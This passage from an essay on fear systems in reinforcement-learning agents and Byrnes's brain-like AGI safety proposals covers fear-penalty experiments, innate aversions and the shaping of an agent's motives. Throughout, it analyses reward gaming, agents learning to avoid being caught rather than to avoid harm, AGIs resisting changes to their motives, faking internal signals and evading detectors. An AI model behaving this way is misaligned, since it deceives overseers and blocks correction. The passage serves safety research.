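The higher the threshold, the more closely something must resemble danger to bring a penalty. Sanchez and colleagues trained each version for 1,000 episodes of up to 150 steps, in five runs. They also tested an older method that compares a single image with its memory, rather than a sequence as the new one does.

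| Method | Average episode length | Average fear penalty | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 29.6 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 6.2 | 0.001 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 3.6 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 9.5 | 0.001 |

Fear with a low or middle threshold helped the agent last longer, but none of the agents learned the task. Their average reward was almost zero, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that had an optimal policy to learn from. Sanchez and colleagues partly blame PPO, which explores too little to find the goal often.

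Episode length is also a weak measure of safety in this world, because an agent that turned on the spot would never reach the street and its episodes would last the full 150 steps. To show that the agents had learned to avoid the street rather than just to move very little, the researchers would need to report how often each agent stepped into it and how far it travelled.

The agent that feared single images lasted only about half as long as the agent without fear. It received some penalty almost all the time, so ending the episode became the best way to stop the penalties. The same termination bias affects walking robots. Although the fear network is separate, its output goes back into the reward, so the agent can still game the reward.

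Sanchez and colleagues compare a low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people treat irrelevant features of a situation as signs of danger. They describe the low-threshold agent as extremely averse to risk, and the high-threshold agent as bolder and more likely to find the goal. The averages only partly support this. The high-threshold agent had shorter episodes, but the middle-threshold agent had the longest, and the task rewards were too small to rank the agents. The threshold clearly changes behaviour, but the comparison with anxiety is loose.

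The method appeals to designers mainly because it needs very few examples, but it still needs some, and here they came from driving an agent towards the street in a simulator. Mineka's young monkeys, by contrast, learned to fear snakes by watching their parents, without anyone staging a dangerous encounter for them.

### What separation adds to a penalty or a constraint

Keeping separate estimates of harm and reward helps an agent adapt when the designer changes the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot estimates that the short route earns 9.5 with a 5% chance of an accident, and the long route earns 5.94 with a 1% chance. At a penalty of 80, the short route scores 5.5 and the long one 5.14, so the robot takes the short one. If the designer raises the penalty to 100, the scores become 4.5 and 4.94, and the robot switches at once. A robot with a single combined estimate could learn about the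 change only by having more accidents. In longer tasks, the separate estimates also need some updating, because they depend on what the agent does later.

Constrained methods already offer this advantage, since many have separate critics for reward and cost. They also set the weight on harm more meaningfully. The multiplier rises while accidents exceed the limit, whereas ω in Mahajan and colleagues' model rises when events are surprising, whether or not much harm is occurring. A designer who knows how many accidents are acceptable can put that number into a constraint, but not into that model.

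The fear models add two things that an ordinary constraint lacks. The first is caution that responds to the agent's uncertainty, which could reduce harm early in training, when a multiplier that starts at zero offers no protection. SOOPER and the pessimistic shields also provide this kind of caution, with guarantees, but they require much more knowledge about the environment. The second is a prepared reaction, such as withdrawing, that danger triggers directly. The agent then does not have to discover a defence by trial and error, though this helps only if the reaction suits the danger.

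A separate memory can also keep an agent from forgetting rare experiences of harm, provided the memory has its own training data. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer does this without copying the brain's circuits. Mahajan and colleagues could not test this benefit because their agents store values in a table, so learning about one state does not make them forget another.

No experiment here compares a separate fear system with a well-chosen penalty or constraint across the full range of settings. This would be fairly easy to test in Mahajan and colleagues' mazes. Researchers could train plain Q-learning agents with penalties from 0.1 to 1 per painful cell, and constrained agents with a range of limits, then plot pain against steps for each. Flexible fear would justify its extra settings if agents using it incurred less pain than any of these agents for the same number of steps. Until someone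 shows this, a designer who can measure the harm should start with a constraint and separate critics, and add a fear system mainly to make the agent more careful while it is learning.

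## Choosing innate aversions for a brain-like AGI

A designer who gives an agent a separate fear system still has to decide which fears the agent should start with. Animals' innate fears evolved. Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. Programmers would have to write the reward function of a brain-like AGI, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to write a safe one.

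### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. On his account, its output is more or less random at first and becomes useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits. It produces innate reactions and supplies the signals, including reward, that train the learning subsystem.

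Byrnes argues that genes cannot attach a reaction like the mouse's flight from an expanding dark disk to the visual cortex. The cortex learns its patterns from experience, so no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent a hawk. The brainstem therefore needs its own crude detector. But the steering subsystem then has no direct access to anything the animal has learned, such as the idea of a hawk behind the barn. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls this the symbol grounding problem.

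In this picture, an innate aversion has three parts. For the fear of spiders, they are:

1. a trigger, which is a brainstem circuit that detects something small and skittering
2. a reaction, which includes physiological arousal and turning the eyes and attention towards the spider
3. a teaching signal, which trains a predictor, probably in the amygdala, to recognise the sights and thoughts that accompany the reaction

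Once trained, the predictor can set off the reaction without the trigger, so a person may feel nervous when told there is a spider behind them.

Byrnes is confident of this division, but other researchers disagree with parts of it. Many evolutionary psychologists think genes build in much more detailed knowledge. Many people also think the brain has a single system that is useful from birth and that experience adjusts. Byrnes is unsure exactly where the visual detectors are. Experiments support innate reactions, but the claim that the rest of the brain learns from scratch is a model. An engineer could build an agent with these two parts whether or not the brain has them.

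### How broad the trigger should be

A crude trigger produces both false positives and false negatives. The spider detector responds to harmless spiders and centipedes, but can miss a venomous spider that keeps still. The same problem would affect an AGI that is supposed to dislike human suffering. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries that if the AGI's detector for people is too narrow, it could be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria. If the detector is too broad, the AGI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

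A narrow trigger can also be evaded. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person could avoid the feeling by closing their eyes. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would learn to do this, much as the agents in the tomato-watering task learned to step into the bucket. The predictor prevents this because the thought of a nearby spider sets off the same reaction as the sight of one.

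### How far back the blame should reach

The simplest rule is to blame whatever the agent is thinking about when the harm occurs. If someone punches you in the back while you are thinking about a television programme, the rule would make you afraid of the programme. Byrnes suggests that the brain mostly avoids this mistake because the pain redirects attention before much learning happens. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* adds that blame can be partial. If a spider once jumps out of an exercise bike, the predictor treats the bike as weak evidence of a spider, which is not quite the same as being scared of the bike.

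This rule would not work for poison, which usually causes nausea hours after a meal. Animals handle the delay through conditioned taste aversion, in which a nauseous animal comes to dislike whatever it tasted a few hours earlier, but not what it tasted seconds or days earlier. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) describe a molecular mechanism that keeps taste neurons marked for several hours after they fire, which could allow nausea to affect the neurons that responded to the earlier taste.

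The brain also limits which cues it readily associates with which harms. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before illness, but they do not easily learn to associate a taste with a shock or a sound with illness.

Discounting alone would be a poor substitute for attributing the penalty only to tastes, which greatly reduces the number of possible causes. For an agent that updates once a second with a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty three hours away shrinks to about a fifty-thousandth of its size. With a factor of 0.9999, about a third of it remains, but the agent may also attribute the penalty to everything else it did in those three hours.

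An aversion learned from nausea can also attach to a food that didn't cause it. One reader of Byrnes's work described a brother who ate mushrooms at a restaurant, later vomited from car sickness on a winding mountain road, and hated mushrooms from then on. Because he avoided them, he had little chance to discover the mistake.

A designer could give a robot a similar rule. Suppose a motor overheats about two hours after the robot carries too heavy a load. The robot could attribute the overheating only to loads it carried between one and three hours earlier. If it carried four parcels in that time and only one was too heavy, it would wrongly attribute the overheating to the other three as well. After several incidents, heavy parcels would stand out because they were present every time. An animal may not survive several poisonings, so it makes sense for it to act on the first. A robot's designer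 can often wait for more incidents, or have someone test the suspect parcels under supervision.

### How fast the aversion should fade

Suppose a predictor with a learning rate of 0.1 has learned to predict a fear reaction to spiders. If every harmless encounter gave it a teaching signal of zero, its prediction would halve in about seven encounters. But the predictor can also trigger the fear reaction itself. If that reaction then serves as the teaching signal, the signal always matches the prediction and the fear never fades. If the signal is nine-tenths the predictor's own output and one-tenth zero, the prediction takes 69 encounters to halve.

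The writer Scott Alexander calls this kind of self-confirming reaction a trapped prior. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that it can make a fear of harmless garden spiders persist through thousands of repetitions, and that changing it may require carefully designed exposure therapy. A person with a trapped prior can stay near the spider and still not learn that it is safe, whereas Solomon's dogs kept jumping because they never stayed to find out that the shock was off.

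But some aversions should fade slowly. Byrnes thinks people learn compassion mainly when others are physically present, and that the brain stops updating it when they are absent. Otherwise, people might gradually learn that it is fine to harm absent friends. A designer could treat the robot's fear of wet floors the same way, updating it only when a moisture sensor detects a wet floor. The fear would then persist through months of crossing dry floors, but weaken if the robot crossed wet floors safely on new non-slip tyres.

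### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes describes two kinds of learning in a brain-like AGI. One improves the agent's model of the world, as when a person learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other changes what the agent wants, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The second kind gradually shapes the agent's motives to fit the reward function.

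Over-sculpting is fitting an agent's motives to the reward so closely that the agent exploits errors in the reward. Under-sculpting is leaving that fit incomplete, so the agent's motives depend on which experiences it happened to have first.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a penalty of 10 for every spill a camera records. It first causes spills in view of the camera and learns a value of −10 for all spills. Later it causes some behind a shelf, out of the camera's view, and receives no penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of hidden spills rises to −4.8 after seven of them and to about −1 after 22. If the designer stopped this learning before the first hidden spill, the robot would keep its aversion to all spills. But if the designer stopped it too early, the robot might not yet have learned that a shiny floor coating is not a spill, and it would then avoid that floor permanently.

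This remedy works only if the robot learns the intended motive first, and Byrnes doubts that an AGI would. He expects "don't get caught being misleading" to come before "don't be misleading", because people react immediately when they catch someone misleading them. That order would leave no good moment to stop. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has described a more hopeful possibility, in which the intended motive is simpler and the AI learns it first. Both views rest on argument rather than experiment.

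A reader of Byrnes's post objected that the two terms suggest a happy medium, when an AGI could have both problems at once. For example, the cleaning robot could learn to ignore hidden spills while still avoiding the harmless coating.

In his 2026 post, Byrnes finds it unsatisfactory either to keep updating an AGI's reactions or to stop. If the updates continue, new technology may eventually lead to situations where the training signal no longer matches what the designers intended. If they stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they once did. He leans towards continued updating, partly because humans already live with that risk.

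### Things the agent never tries

An agent can also prevent its own motives from changing by avoiding certain experiences. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. Reading about them does not create a craving, so he won't develop one if he never smokes. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. The usual form of sampling asymmetry follows a bad experience, whereas here the agent avoids something because it expects it might come to like it.

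This can protect an agent with good motives, but an AGI with motives its designers dislike might also avoid the experiences that would correct them. Byrnes expects most AGIs to resist changes to their motives, because an agent is less likely to achieve a long-term goal if it stops wanting to. He compares this to a person leading a disarmament project who refuses a drug that would make them content with the world as it is.

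He does not think this resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older. A reader replied that this may not apply to an AGI far more capable than humans, because most people do not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting those goals.

Random exploration weakens both kinds of avoidance. Suppose that not smoking has a value of 0, that an agent's foresight of illness gives smoking a value of −1, and that each cigarette brings an immediate reward of 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, two cigarettes chosen at random raise the value of smoking to 0.14, so the agent then smokes by choice. Random choices can therefore remove a useful fear as well as correct a mistaken one. A designer should exclude actions like smoking from random exploration.

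### Rewards that depend on internal states

An aversion can respond to outcomes or to the agent's own plans. When people feel nauseous, even planning to eat cake is unpleasant, so they drop the plan before taking a bite. A penalty based on outcomes comes only after the harm, and only if someone detects it. Byrnes's argument about getting caught starts from this limitation.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes uses "behaviorist" for rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. He argues that a safe brain-like AGI would need rewards that also depend on what it is thinking. Such rewards would not be enough to make it safe. Curiosity, for example, is a reward that depends on what the AGI is thinking, and he thinks it makes the problem harder.

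Compassion is his main example of a helpful one. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button to destroy a planet of happy aliens. He would never meet the aliens, and nobody would ever know what he did. He would still refuse, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a circuit that could produce this feeling:

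1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch switch on a signal that means "thinking of another person". Predictors learn to switch it on when the person is absent.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings.
3. Predictors that have learned to recognise one's own pleasure and displeasure now respond to what the other person seems to feel.
4. The steering subsystem turns the result into a reward or a penalty, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and how important the encounter seems.

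In its simplest form, the last step multiplies three numbers:

reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

If a friend (+1) seems to be in pain (−4) and the encounter is moderately important (0.5), the reward is the product, −2. If an enemy (−1) seems to be in the same pain, the reward is +2, which is spite. Byrnes suggests keeping friendliness positive in an AGI, although an AGI with no spite at all might be worse at recognising spite in people.

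The evidence for this circuit is indirect. Almost all animals behave differently towards members of their own species, so they must have some way to detect them. Byrnes also cites an experiment by Márquez and colleagues (2015), in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and one by Bartal and colleagues (2014), in which rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them. But he acknowledges that a simpler mechanism could explain both results. For instance, rats might find the squeaks of a happy rat rewarding. He does not know where the "thinking of another person" signal is, and he describes his account of particular social instincts as speculative.

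Byrnes has also changed his mind about why compassion works. In 2025, he attributed it partly to the brain pausing updates when other people are absent. In 2026, he called that connection misleading, because under-sculpting by itself leads to phobias and risk aversion rather than kindness. He now thinks compassion depends on the reward responding to the right thing, which in his example is the belief that the aliens are happy.

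### Whether an agent could fool these signals

One reader warned that an AI might fake the internal signs of sincerity. This is plausible because people already influence their own innate reactions. For example, a person who cannot cry at will may produce a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. People also avoid thinking about the suffering of others because it is unpleasant. A penalty for thinking about harm could teach an AGI to do the same, so that it causes harm without thinking about the victims.

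An agent can also remove an aversion without changing its plans. Another reader gave the example of someone whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. The smell discourages them from using the passage but not from buying a mask. An AGI that disliked a certain kind of thought might similarly find a way to stop disliking it. An aversion is harder to evade if it also covers plans to weaken it.

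A third reader suggested making the AGI pessimistic about anything it is unsure of, by subtracting five standard deviations of uncertainty from each estimate of reward. A plan with an estimated reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would then score −5. If a safe experiment reduced the standard deviation to 1, the score would rise to 5 and the AGI could go ahead. This gives the AGI a reason to investigate before it acts. But the method depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty, and a reward signal that is wrong but has low estimated uncertainty would still mislead the AGI.

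### Fear of risk and dislike of confusion

Byrnes does not think fear of being caught would make an AGI kind. But a reader of his 2026 post defended a broader aversion to risk, citing *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world.

Byrnes replied with a case in which another developer's AI may soon kill everyone. The risk-averse AI can rebel and try to prevent this itself, give honest advice that people may ignore, or give pleasing but useless advice for a guaranteed $500. If it values the $500 enough not to rebel, it may also prefer giving the pleasing advice to giving the honest advice. The reader disputed the odds, arguing that honest attempts to reduce the danger would almost certainly help. They did not resolve the disagreement.

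Byrnes currently considers a dislike of feeling confused the most promising aversion. He thinks people who have it tend to admire others who explain things clearly, and come to take pride in being honest and clear themselves. An AGI with this pride might tell people the truth even when they did not want to hear it. He bases the idea largely on his own temperament and is unsure how the mechanism works. He expects a plan built on it to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

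### Testing the conjectures

Researchers could test many of these ideas without building a brain-like AGI.

| Conjecture | Current basis | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Innate visual reactions do not depend on what the cortex has learned | Experiments on innate reactions, plus a model of the brain | Silence the visual cortex of mice before they first see an expanding disk, and check whether they still flee |
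| A signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem marks thoughts of others | Conjecture from indirect evidence | Trace the connections from the brain's face detectors, silence each candidate in turn, and see whether the animal stops helping others but still reacts to its own pain |
| An agent learns to avoid being caught before it learns to avoid the harm | Argument | Save copies of the agents throughout training in the grid world with the supervisor, and check whether any copy reaches the goal without crossing the penalised tile when the supervisor is absent |
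| Rewards that depend on internal states are harder to game | Argument from human compassion | Penalise a simple agent for internal activity linked to misbehaviour, and measure the misbehaviour separately |
| Dislike of confusion leads to honesty | Introspection | Measure both in people, using situations where nobody could detect a lie |

The fourth test resembles one that a reader suggested in reply to Byrnes. A coding agent would sometimes see the test cases its program must pass, although its designers do not want it to use them. The designers would penalise internal activity that accompanies the use of these test cases early in training. If the agent later used the test cases without producing that activity, it would have learned to evade the penalty. The designers could vary the strength of the penalty and whether the detector for this activity keeps learning, to find out whether any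 setting prevents the evasion or only delays it.
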